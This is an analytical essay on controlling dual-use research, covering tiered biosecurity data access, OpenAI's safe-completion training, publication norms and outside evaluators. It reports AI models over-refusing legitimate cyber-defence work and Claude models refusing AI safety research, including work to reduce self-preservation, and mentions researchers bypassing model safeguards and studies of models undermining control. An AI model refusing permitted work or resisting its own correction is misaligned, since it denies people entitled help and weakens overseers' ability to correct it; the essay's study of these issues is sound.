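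The public paper explains the weakness and the improvement. The sensitive data and software are available only through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), under a tiered system. Other scientists can still reproduce and extend the work, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. As far as Microsoft knows, *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse this arrangement.

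Carter and Butchello describe how the tiers might work in a case study of a "small, international organization". They don't name it, but the details closely match this project. The organization held software for making altered sequences, collections of those sequences and records of which ones the screening had missed. It was considering three requirements for applicants: proof of identity, an affiliation with the life sciences and a reasonable explanation of why they wanted the material. The tier would determine how many of these an applicant had to meet. Successful applicants would also sign an agreement that varied with the material.

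These decisions take staff time for every applicant, and legal advice on contracts and export controls. Microsoft therefore gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently. Permanent funding also means staff will be available to reconsider old decisions. Records of what the screening missed in 2023 should become less dangerous as suppliers install better software, and IBBIS could then open the lower tiers to more people.

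The Paraphrase Project had several advantages over the H5N1 papers. Its scientists arranged access before publication, one organisation could handle the applications, and most DNA suppliers needed only the patch, whereas flu laboratories had needed the details. The project is good evidence that a journal will accept graded access, but weaker evidence that the system could cope with thousands of urgent applications.

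### Delay in an emergency

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by the same author as the February post on tiered access and published a month later, considers a scenario in which the data levels already existed in January 2020. Scientists shared the virus's genome openly on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus enters human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine designs before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that research might have fallen under level 3 or 4.

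Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak, but the exception might come too late. In January 2020, a panel of experts would have had to meet and agree on it before anyone knew how serious the COVID-19 outbreak would become, and even a short delay could have held up vaccines and tests.

An exception that starts automatically would be better than one that waits for a panel's decision. Restrictions on a virus could lapse as soon as health authorities confirm that it is spreading between people, and return only if experts decide that the outbreak is minor. Vaccine and testing laboratories could also get approval in advance. Under either measure, data about a spreading virus could still help someone make it worse, but the need for treatment during an outbreak is certain, unlike the misuse.

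### Exclusion of outsiders

Checks on legitimacy tend to favour people at rich, established institutions. Several of the experts whom Carter and Butchello interviewed worried about scientists at new or poorly funded organisations, particularly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. An independent researcher may have no institutional email address, and a competent scientist in a small country may be unknown to anyone at the organisation deciding on access. One foundation in the case studies had never needed formal checks because it mostly worked with people it already knew. This approach takes little effort, but it excludes legitimate researchers whom the organisation doesn't know.

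Nationality is another barrier, since some foreign scientists might be unable or unwilling to use a platform run by a US government laboratory. One interviewee also said that scientists may not want to identify themselves for fear that their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Export rules may add to the problem. AsiaOne reports that in October 2026 China proposed restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws.

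Defenders of managed access reply that open release also excludes people. A free model is little use to someone without the hardware and expertise to run it, while a hosted version with a simple interface can reach many more users. This is a good answer for a biologist who wants a prediction, but it is less convincing for a researcher who wants to inspect the model or test its developer's claims, which often requires deeper access. Carter and Butchello recommend flexible criteria, free or cheap access, and people who can consider unusual applications, all of which cost more than an automatic check for a university email address.

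### Leaks and gatekeepers

A scheme that sends out files depends on every recipient's honesty and computer security. A signed agreement gives the owner a legal remedy after a leak but does not get the file back. Hidden marks in the file may identify the leaker, unless the leaker removed them. Keeping the material on a secure server reduces the risk but makes the server a single valuable target. Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems through suppliers' software, which shows that even a well-funded company can have weak points.

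Restricting access can still be worthwhile if the material later leaks, provided defenders have used the delay to prepare. But a gatekeeper who expects perfect secrecy may neglect those preparations. The Paraphrase team was wise to deploy patches before publishing, because a later leak would do less damage.

Graded access also gives power to whoever grants it. A company can favour its customers, turn away critics or restrict a competitor and call the decision a safety measure. Shevlane replies that giving everyone a copy of a model does not distribute power as evenly as it seems to. Each person can use the model but has no say in how anyone else uses it, and powerful people may benefit most. For example, an employee can't set up an AI surveillance system at work to monitor the boss.

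This is a fair argument against treating open release as democratic in itself, but it doesn't justify leaving the decision to a company. Shevlane agrees and suggests that governments or independent bodies set the rules, including a minimum level of access for outside researchers. Bloomfield and colleagues want a neutral body to decide, with guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. They cite the US committees that control access to human genetic data, which can take months to answer and whose decisions are very hard to challenge.

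Gatekeepers could also publish how many people apply, how many they refuse and how long they take to decide. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether a scheme is stopping dangerous applicants or mostly turning away people its staff don't know.

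## AI systems that give general answers and withhold detail

Most people who ask a chatbot about a dangerous subject have not applied for access, so the developer must decide how much the chatbot should tell them while knowing little about them beyond what they type. Developers first trained models either to answer such questions or to refuse. In 2025 OpenAI adopted a method called safe completion, in which the model answers as far as a safety policy allows and leaves out operational detail.

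### Judging the request

Refusal training, the older method, teaches a model to treat each request as safe or unsafe and either answer in full or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how easily this goes wrong. They gave OpenAI's o3 model two versions of a question about lighting fireworks from a distance, both asking for the same technical figures. o3 fully answered the version that read like an engineering exercise, but refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious with a one-line apology.

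Refusal training favours people who word their questions well, including practised attackers. In a subject like virology, it also makes developers choose between a model that turns away students and doctors and one that might give dangerous detail to someone who only sounds like a student or doctor.

### Judging the answer

Safe-completion training teaches a model to consider whether its answer would be dangerous, whoever receives it. GPT-5, the first model OpenAI trained this way, declined to give the fireworks figures. It referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a list of questions for a supplier. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter account of the method, points out that the person asking might be preparing a Fourth of July display or building explosives. A professional who runs displays would get less from GPT-5 than from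 o3, although the manufacturer should be able to supply the missing figures.

The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples. OpenAI attaches the relevant safety policy to a request and has a reasoning model consult it before answering. Another model discards unsafe answers. OpenAI then removes the policy from the request and trains the new model to produce the same reasoning and answer, so the model learns to apply the policy from memory. The examples include full answers to harmless questions, general answers to restricted ones, and polite refusals with alternatives where even a partial answer would be unsafe.

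In the second stage, the model writes its own answers and adjusts to earn higher scores. One scoring model rates each answer's safety, *s*, and another its helpfulness, *h*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is *h* × *s*. An answer can count as helpful without doing what the user asked, for example by explaining a refusal clearly or suggesting a safer way to reach the same goal.

The scores below are invented to show how this works.

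| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General answer | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| General answer with one borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

Multiplying the two scores gives a dangerous answer zero reward, however useful it is. Averaging them would give complete dangerous instructions 0.5, almost as much as the bare refusal. But multiplication also lets helpfulness make up for a small breach of the policy, so the answer with a borderline detail scores higher than the fully safe one. How often this happens depends on how severely the safety scorer penalizes small breaches.

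OpenAI also changed the policy that the scorers apply. The old policy on crime required the model to refuse requests that sought, or closely resembled, advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new one, the test is whether the answer would amount to "meaningful facilitation", meaning that it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Instructions, troubleshooting help and brainstorming can all do this. If a user asks about the methods of car thieves, the model can give a broad overview of well-known ones. But it should refuse even general information to someone who clearly states an intention to cause harm.

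### Reported results

Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related requests from real ChatGPT use and had an AI model grade the answers. Of two experimental models that differed only in their safety training, the one given safe-completion training answered dual-use requests more safely and slightly more helpfully. GPT-5's answers to dual-use requests were safe nine percentage points more often than o3's, but the two models differ in many ways besides safety training, so it may account for only part of the gain.

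Helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a four-point scale. This gain is less impressive than it sounds, because OpenAI had trained the model to offer safety advice or alternatives when it refused, and the scale scores such refusals higher than bare ones, which get the lowest mark.

The method also made failures less serious. On 620 requests related to biological risks, the two experimental models were about equally safe, but the one with safe-completion training was about half a point more helpful. The grader rated the potential harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers to these requests, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

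Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged answers to 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the experimental safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the matching refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful in 30%. These are good results, but they all come from OpenAI's own researchers, and reviewers still considered about one in ten of the safe-completion model's answers unsafe or borderline unsafe.

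OpenAI kept largely the same safety measures for a later model, according to OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025).

### The written rules

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document on how its models should behave. In the version of 27 October 2025, the rule against providing information hazards forbids detailed, actionable steps for activities that are illicit or could harm people or property, including any step towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon (OpenAI, 2025). If information also has legitimate uses, the model should keep to neutral facts and leave out procedures, calculations and any strategic advice that would make harm more likely.

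Under this rule, the model may confirm that US regulations on dangerous pathogens cover the Ebola virus, but it must refuse to explain how to turn a tiny sample of a dangerous agent into a larger amount. OpenAI redacted parts of the second example in its rulebook.

The rule makes no exception for history or education, so a historian who wants the exact recipe from an old criminal case gets the same answer as anyone else. It does let the model translate, summarise or tidy up a hazardous document that the user supplies, provided the model adds no missing steps and corrects no errors in the instructions. OpenAI reasons that the extra risk is minimal because the user already has the information. This exception helps a biosecurity reviewer who needs a summary of a worrying paper. The reasoning is weaker for translation, since a document is of little use to someone who can't read it, although OpenAI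 points out that other tools can translate it too.

OpenAI has since revised the Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announced a version organised around five values, including minimising harm. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new Spec similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice, with the company's "red line" principles unchanged. Dual-use questions are often difficult, and Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

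Anthropic's equivalent document is the constitution for its Claude models. In Mowshowitz's comparison, OpenAI's Spec consists of principles and rules of action, while the constitution emphasises character and virtue, and the October update may have widened the difference. Outsiders can check fairly easily whether a model followed a rule, such as one against giving step-by-step instructions. A model that relies on judgement may do better in unforeseen cases, but researchers will find its answers harder to predict.

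Neither kind of document guarantees the behaviour it describes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) admits that the company's models don't fully follow the Spec, partly because training can lag behind changes to the rules and can't cover every situation.

### A shopkeeper's question at three levels

In an early example from OpenAI's Model Spec, the owner of a small shop asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. OpenAI wanted the model to list some common methods and labeled a refusal as the wrong response.

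The most general answer is that thieves hide goods in bags or under clothing, swap price labels, or work in pairs so that one can distract the staff. Thieves already know this, but it may be useful to a new shopkeeper.

A more detailed answer would include remedies, such as keeping small, expensive items within sight of the till, training staff to check that labels match products, and moving shelves that block the view. A thief could use this advice to recognise a badly run shop, but would learn just as much by walking round it.

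An operational answer would explain how to remove a particular make of security tag without setting off the alarm. A shop owner might have a good reason to ask, such as deciding whether to buy the tags, but a thief could use the same answer immediately. A safe completion would say that tags vary in how well they resist tampering and suggest asking the supplier for test results.

The model cannot check whether the user really owns a shop. This matters a great deal for the third answer but hardly at all for the first two, which are suitable for anyone.

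### Answers that add up

Someone who wanted to defeat the tag could ask how such tags work, then why they sometimes fail, then what causes false alarms. Each answer might pass as general knowledge, but together they could come close to the answer the model withheld.

Yuan and colleagues recognise that attackers often start with a general discussion and then push the model for specifics. However, their reward scores one final answer at a time, and they graded each answer separately. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how well safe completions withstand a series of increasingly specific questions.

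A model that takes the whole conversation into account could stop answering once its answers together revealed the detail it was meant to withhold. According to Constantin, the 2026 Spec has new guidance on using context such as past chats and memories, which could help if OpenAI applies it to this problem. But users can open a second account or put half of their questions to another company's model. A developer could allow for this by making every answer vaguer, but that would make the model less useful to everyone who asks only one question.

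### Whose definition of operational

The developer decides what counts as operational detail, and its definition may not suit a researcher. The 2025 rule required models to leave out calculations and strategic insights that could increase the risk of harm. Righetti's estimate of the risk from AI-assisted bioterrorism consisted largely of calculations, and it was useful because it showed how much a change in one barrier could matter. A cautious model might refuse to help with similar work, even though the result wouldn't explain how to make a virus. It might still list well-known methods of attack, which could create an attention hazard.

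A researcher who disagrees with the decision can't override it. OpenAI, in its account of the Spec, describes its safety limits as hard rules that neither users nor the developers who build on its models can change. The Spec leaves out some of the company's internal policy distinctions, so outsiders can read the general principle but may not be able to read the detailed policy behind a particular answer. They can send feedback, and OpenAI says public criticism has led to many changes.

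It helps to tell users what an answer leaves out, as GPT-5 did in its answer about fireworks, because they could then look elsewhere. A vague answer that seemed complete would be worse than a refusal, because a researcher might rely on it.

### Refusals of cyber defenders

People who defend computer systems have to discuss attacks in the same words as the attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects them. It tests three models from 2024 on 2,390 legitimate requests from a US competition in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers.

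The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the downloadable Llama 3.3 6.6%. Refusals were most common for some of the most important defensive work:

| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Making systems harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to incidents | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

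The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. Part of this gap may reflect harder or more sensitive tasks, because the two groups appear to contain different requests, although Campbell and colleagues describe them as equivalent in meaning. A statistical model that looked only for attack terms and statements of authority predicted refusals poorly, scoring 0.572 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One that used each request's overall meaning scored 0.827.

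The models were more likely to refuse students who said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition, the defending team or some other sign of authority, and 11.6% of those that did not. When the researchers reworded refused requests to remove these signs, the rate fell to 13.7%. Some of that fall may be chance, because a model that refuses a question once may answer it on a second attempt. The models refused 50% of requests that had both an attack term and a sign of authority, but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests.

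The overall rate is probably too high. Campbell and colleagues counted refusals with a program that searched the answers for certain phrases, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful answer about malware could easily contain either. Three of the researchers read 200 answers and found refusals in 35% of them, while the program had found refusals in 50%. The program had flagged only 12.2% of the full set, so the 200 answers can't have been typical and can't be used to work out the true rate.

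All three models came out before OpenAI introduced safe completions, which should prevent some of these refusals. Advice on securing a server is harmless however the question is worded, so a model that judges the answer should rarely withhold it. Malware analysis is harder because the defender often needs the specifics. Campbell and colleagues count generic guidance without actionable detail as a form of refusal, while Yuan and colleagues would reward it as a helpful and safe answer. Campbell and colleagues' view is closer to the truth for a student whose server is under attack.

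When a model refuses a request, a person can rephrase it or look up the answer, but an AI agent that defends a network on its own may fail at that step. The agent's instructions are also likely to state that it has permission, which might make refusals more likely. Attackers can avoid refusals by using a model without safeguards. But the study included no malicious requests, so it can't show how many attacks such refusals prevent.

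### Refusals of safety research

AISI found a different kind of refusal when it tested models as research assistants in simulated work at an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused safety research tasks. GPT-5 and the older Opus 4.1 refused far less often.

The two models objected mainly to the aim of some research, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself or to report wrongdoing to outsiders. They also objected to helping train themselves and to tasks they thought too far-reaching for an AI system to do without human approval. Operational detail had little to do with their refusals. Telling a model that the research would change a different model made no difference to the overall refusal rate.

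Another AI system ran the simulated conversations with instructions to look for misconduct, which put some pressure on the models. When that system didn't have those instructions, Sonnet 4.5 refused ordinary research tasks less often, but Opus 4.5 refused them slightly more often.

Sonnet 4.5 also refused two requests from AISI's staff during their own work. It declined to format some text for the study on the grounds that this would help research on deception or harmful capabilities. It also declined to help edit transcripts so that a model being tested would report that it was in real use. It agreed after a researcher explained in writing why the work mattered, but the pre-release Opus 4.5 still refused. Two anecdotes can't establish how common such refusals are, but they show that a model may refuse even a harmless task like formatting text.

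The problem seems to have been temporary. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports near-zero refusals of safety research by two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, in a larger set of 297 scenarios. AISI had also changed its tests, so the two rounds aren't exactly comparable. Anthropic's emphasis on character can't fully explain the earlier refusals, even though the models objected on something like moral grounds, because Claude models released both before and after them seldom refused.

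Safety researchers want near-zero refusal, but it could also be a weakness. Someone who wanted to remove a model's safeguards could describe the project as safety research, and these results don't show whether the newer models would detect this.

### Verified identity

An attacker can easily claim to be a defender, so a model has some reason to distrust the claim. The developer can instead verify the user's identity, much as vetted access programmes do, and let the model give that account more detail. For a security firm that analyses malware every day, this would probably remove most unnecessary refusals.

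Verified access would do less for the students in the competition, who might not qualify and couldn't wait days for approval during an attack. The developer would also have to train the model to treat verified users differently. If the user's permission were just another line of text in the prompt, the model might treat the request as more suspicious, as the models from 2024 apparently did.

A criminal could still steal a verified account. Verification also would not have prevented the refusals that AISI found. The models were doing simulated work inside Anthropic, where users would be about as trustworthy as possible, and they refused because of the research itself.

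Verifying users' identities therefore shifts much of the problem to whoever approves the accounts. This still helps when the right answer depends on who is asking, because a person can check an employer or a licence and a model usually can't. If a model gives everyone full general answers, people doing policy-level analysis, such as judging whether a threat is serious, should rarely need to prove who they are.

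## Who decides what is withheld, and who checks

The developer of a chatbot decides what the chatbot leaves out, and users can't overrule the developer. But authors, employers, conferences, review committees, outside evaluators and governments can all withhold research findings, or press someone else to withhold them. They know different things about the danger, and most have reasons unrelated to safety for preferring publicity or secrecy.

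### Authors

Authors know which steps of their work were hard and which details another person would need to repeat it. They are usually worse at predicting how a criminal would use it. They also gain from publishing, because jobs and grants depend on publications and other researchers are more likely to cite a tool they can download.

Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, examined what authors do when their work is plainly dual-use. They read 54 papers from 2023 to 2026, each introducing an AI agent that attacks computer systems. Anyone who obtains such an agent can use it against a system whose owner never agreed to a test.

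| What the paper reported | Papers out of 54 |
|---|---|
| Protection for the researchers' own test environment | 49 |
| Recognition that the agent could be misused | 31 |
| Release of the code | 21 |
| Release of attack prompts without the full code | 6 |
| Code withheld or restricted for security reasons | 4 |
| Any advice for defenders, however general | 17 |
| At least one concrete countermeasure | 8 |

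Of the 31 papers that recognised the risk of misuse, seven reported a concrete countermeasure: restricting access to the agent, reporting a flaw to whoever can fix it, or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Nine gave only general security advice and 15 offered neither. Authors who released code or prompts acknowledged the risk more often than those who did not (19 of 27 papers, against 12 of 27), so awareness of the danger evidently didn't lead them to withhold anything.

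In nine papers, researchers bypassed an AI model's safeguards, and none reported telling the model's developer. Happe and Cito trace the practice to two early papers in the field, one of them their own.

The audit covers what authors wrote, which may differ from what they did. Twenty-three papers do not mention whether the code is available, and some of those authors may have withheld it for safety. Most of the agents automate known attacks, for which ordinary security advice is a reasonable response. Only one paper reported a new vulnerability, and its authors told the maker. The audit doesn't measure whether anyone has misused the released agents.

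An employer or a conference can overrule an author only if the author needs its approval, and anyone can post a paper and its code online in an afternoon. Happe and Cito found 19 papers only as preprints and 35 in a database of published work. The preprints discussed ethics about one and a half times as often, although the difference could be chance, so this sample doesn't show that formal review led to more discussion of ethics.

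### Companies and institutes

An organisation can see several projects at once, pay for specialist advice and stop its own staff from publishing, but it may also have a product to protect. OpenAI and MIRI made early attempts to withhold AI research for very different reasons, and their attempts left different amounts of evidence.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a much smaller version. The company feared people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

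Other people had meanwhile tried to copy GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to release a version that summer but decided against it after talking to OpenAI and others. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two students at Brown University, released a model the same size as the full GPT-2. They estimated the computing cost at about $50,000 and argued that if they could do it, so could anyone with bad intentions.

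The staged release of GPT-2 gave researchers some months to study how convincing its text was and how to detect it. Nobody can tell whether the delay also prevented harm, since the full model did little noticeable damage once it was out. Critics accused OpenAI of using the supposed danger as advertising, and the announcement did bring GPT-2 far more attention than an ordinary release would have. OpenAI then sold hosted access to its next model, GPT-3, which was safer than giving the weights away and also brought in revenue.

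MIRI, which had much less to sell, announced in November 2018 that most of its new research would be "nondisclosed by default", meaning that results would stay inside the institute unless someone specifically decided to release them. MIRI worried that ideas for making AI easier to control might also help people build more powerful AI. It also believed its researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to explain every idea to outsiders or judge whether it was safe to share.

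Two years later MIRI told its supporters that this research had largely failed, meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. By 2024 the institute had turned mostly to policy and public communication. Because most of the work is still unpublished, outsiders, including MIRI's donors, can't judge whether the ideas were dangerous, whether withholding them prevented any harm, or whether critics would have found the problems sooner.

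In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues suggest a more formal arrangement for AI companies. Each company would have a Catastrophic Risk Review Board, drawn from its safety and security teams, which would use a questionnaire before any decision to publish a finding or share a model. Researchers would store withheld findings in a private repository with a time stamp, so they could later prove they had a result first. This could remove one selfish reason to publish. But board members would work for the company whose plans they might need to block, and the chief executive could presumably overrule them.

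### Conferences and journals

Conferences and journals can ask a lot of authors because a good publication helps their careers. But they see the work only after it is finished, and their reviewers usually know more about the technique than about its misuse. Authors can also post a rejected paper online.

Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) is an early attempt to divide the responsibility. The Partnership, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and campaign groups, made two recommendations to each of three groups.

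For individual researchers:

1. Report the paper's contribution and motivation, its possible consequences and the computing power it used.
2. Make discussion of consequences a normal part of research.

For research leaders:

3. Review possible consequences earlier, when it is still easy to change the plan.
4. Praise researchers who point out harmful consequences.

For conferences and journals:

5. Judge whether authors have thought seriously about consequences.
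6. Set up a separate process for papers that may be too risky to publish.

Keeping the last two separate is sensible, because an ordinary reviewer can tell whether an author has thought about misuse but may not know whether a paper would help a criminal. The fourth recommendation addresses a real disincentive, since a researcher who reports a danger may lose funding, or lose credit to a rival during a long review. The first carries a risk, because computing costs help a reviewer estimate how many people could copy the work but also help a would-be copier judge whether they could do it.

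The largest AI conferences have adopted parts of this. NeurIPS required a statement of broader impact in 2020 and replaced it with a checklist in 2021. The 2025 checklist included questions about harmful uses and about safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. Authors could answer "no" if they gave a reason, and reviewers could refer a worrying paper to separate ethics reviewers. ICML required an impact statement in 2025 but supplied a stock sentence for authors who saw nothing worth highlighting.

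Security conferences have become stricter. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six of them. In the table, "sometimes" means that a rule applies only to certain papers or that the conference encourages a practice without requiring it.

| Conference | Separate ethics section | Weighing of harms and benefits | Mitigations | Discussion of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
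| IEEE S&P | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| ACM CCS | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| NDSS | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| IEEE EuroS&P | No | Yes | No | No |
| ACM AsiaCCS | No | No | No | No |

All six reserve the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds, but none requires every author to discuss misuse. USENIX Security requires the most from authors, who must describe their mitigations or list the unmitigated risks, and explain why they decided to go ahead. The EuroS&P and AsiaCCS rules are only a sentence or two long, so authors have to guess what would satisfy them.

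Only 20 of the 54 papers in the audit had the separate ethics section that USENIX Security and IEEE S&P now require. That number will surely rise, because a section is easy to write. Happe and Cito doubt that this will improve protection, since authors can meet most of the rules by describing harms without reducing them. They want authors to say how they are releasing the agent and how defenders can protect themselves, and to report any bypassed safeguards to the model's developer. Reporting to the developer seems the most useful, because the developer can act on the report and a reviewer can easily check that it was sent.

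Conferences can also discourage authors from withholding risky material. Partnership on AI describes a team that decides publishing its training data would be irresponsible and then has its paper rejected because the conference requires all data to be public.

### A named committee

Authors who withhold something rarely have to explain the decision. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes making the decision a public record. Navaie wants researchers to be as open as possible about their evidence even when they withhold the dangerous part. Drug companies similarly publish how they tested a drug and what side effects they found, but not how they manufacture it.

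The proposal has four levels of disclosure:

| Level | What the researchers release |
|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data where the law allows, the evaluation method, overall results and a summary of uncertainties |
| L1, public with redactions | The same material without dangerous prompts, weights or attack details, and with a recorded reason for each restriction |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material for vetted outsiders who repeat the work or try to break it |
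| L3, delayed release | The existence of the material and the reason for the delay now, and the material itself once the risk has fallen |

A committee would have to approve any restriction. It would include at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside specialist in the subject. If the knowledge were proprietary, a company could use its own safety team in place of the specialist, but it would still need a named outside reviewer for any claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk. If the company meant to use that claim to justify releasing an AI system, a standing body would have to make the decision and keep minutes.

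The committee would complete and sign a justification in five parts:

1. who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale;
2. how plausible the misuse is and how much harm it would do;
3. whether redaction, summary figures or controlled access would reduce the risk;
4. which of the four levels applies;
5. a date or condition for reconsidering the decision.

If any part is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. Whoever wants secrecy therefore has to justify it, whereas MIRI's policy puts that burden on whoever wants to disclose.

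A public log would then show the level, the review date, the kinds of material withheld and the names of the committee members who signed. Anyone could appeal on the grounds that the restriction was too broad, the committee was not independent enough or the review date had passed. Appeals would go to a new committee, at least half of whose members had no part in the first decision. Navaie expects people to reason more carefully if their names are on the result, and an objector would know whom to argue with.

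The review date is probably the best part of this. A restriction with no end date tends to stay in place because nobody has a reason to reopen it, and an expired one would be embarrassing to leave in the log. The committee's composition is weaker. The lead researcher knows the most about the work but also has the most to gain from the outcome, and up to half of an appeal committee could have approved the original restriction. Navaie sets no voting rule, though it matters a great deal whether one member can block a release or a majority must agree. An appellant would also have to argue that a restriction is too broad without seeing what it covers.

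The log is also a security risk, because a thief could learn from it what exists and who has read it. *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the NSA's warning that foreign intelligence services are targeting AI companies' "models, research, and people". This is a reason to keep the log's descriptions vague and perhaps to give some names only to an auditor.

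Nobody has tested the proposed committee, but Navaie tried the accompanying scoring system on eight well-known papers. A second person scored three of them, and the two scorers mostly agreed, but their agreement does not show that a committee would judge danger well. In a separate pilot, Navaie found that none of ten AI alignment papers cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack test of its central claim. The sample is tiny, but the result is consistent with the wider complaint that hardly anyone checks this research.

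Navaie's committee would also have no power of its own, so an AI company could ignore it unless a journal, funder or regulator insisted otherwise. By contrast, the government-wide body that reviews risky biology can advise an agency to refuse funding.

### Outside evaluators

Some companies let outside specialists see material they withhold from the public. For example, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, based on a version that included five passages Anthropic had redacted from the public one. METR also saw a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark wherever its conclusions relied on evidence that readers couldn't see. Readers still have to trust METR, but that is better than having to trust the company that made the redactions.

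Evaluators want to publish interesting findings, but they also want the company to invite them back, so the terms of access matter as much as their skill. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

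In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Delay is reasonable when a report describes a flaw that the company needs time to fix, but much less so if the public sees the report only after the company has released the model.

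"Confidential" also covers more than "dangerous", because it can include business plans and embarrassing results. On paper, METR's staff at Anthropic therefore seem to have the stronger right to publish. But much depends on how each company uses its powers, and neither arrangement has run long enough to show that.

Limits on outside researchers' access can hide more than redactions do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised them "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the company's pilot program much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but agrees that the pilot falls well short of the promise. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff have six weeks on site to review OpenAI's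 own tests for behaviour such as deception.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project in which six people would spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control. The plan covered training, testing and use inside OpenAI. By early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, was complaining that OpenAI had interpreted the plan as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the agreement.

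They at least know that there is a dispute. Apollo Research had insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". Every evaluator should ask for this. The evaluator can then tell readers if a company has removed a paragraph or closed off a whole subject, so that they don't mistake silence for a clean result. But no outsider can force the company to grant more access, so the evaluator's last resort is to leave and say why.

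### Governments

Governments have intelligence about hostile states and criminals that no researcher has, and they can compel people to obey. But they also have their own reasons for secrecy. An agency that breaks foreign codes may want a security flaw left unfixed, and any agency may want to hide a mistake. Courts and legislatures can overrule officials, but only on matters they know about.

The simplest tool is classification, which makes it a crime for people with authorised access to disclose certain information. In the United States, officials can generally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so they usually can't classify a company's own discovery. Nuclear weapons are the exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is "born secret", meaning it is secret from the moment it exists, whoever thought of it. Partnership on AI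 mentions doubts about whether such a broad rule is constitutional. Congress has not passed an equivalent law for AI.

For ordinary science, President Reagan set the main US policy in 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists normally publish and share widely, as opposed to proprietary or industrial work. Under the directive, these results should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires controlling federally funded fundamental research, the government should classify it and impose no other restriction unless a statute provides for one.

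NSDD-189 protects scientists from vague demands to keep quiet about unclassified work. It explains why the government could only ask the journals to redact the H5N1 papers, which were unclassified. But it is a presidential directive, so a later president can replace it. It was also written for universities and laboratories that receive federal money. Companies pay for most research on the leading AI models and treat much of it as proprietary, so the policy gives little protection to the AI research that officials are most likely to want to restrict.

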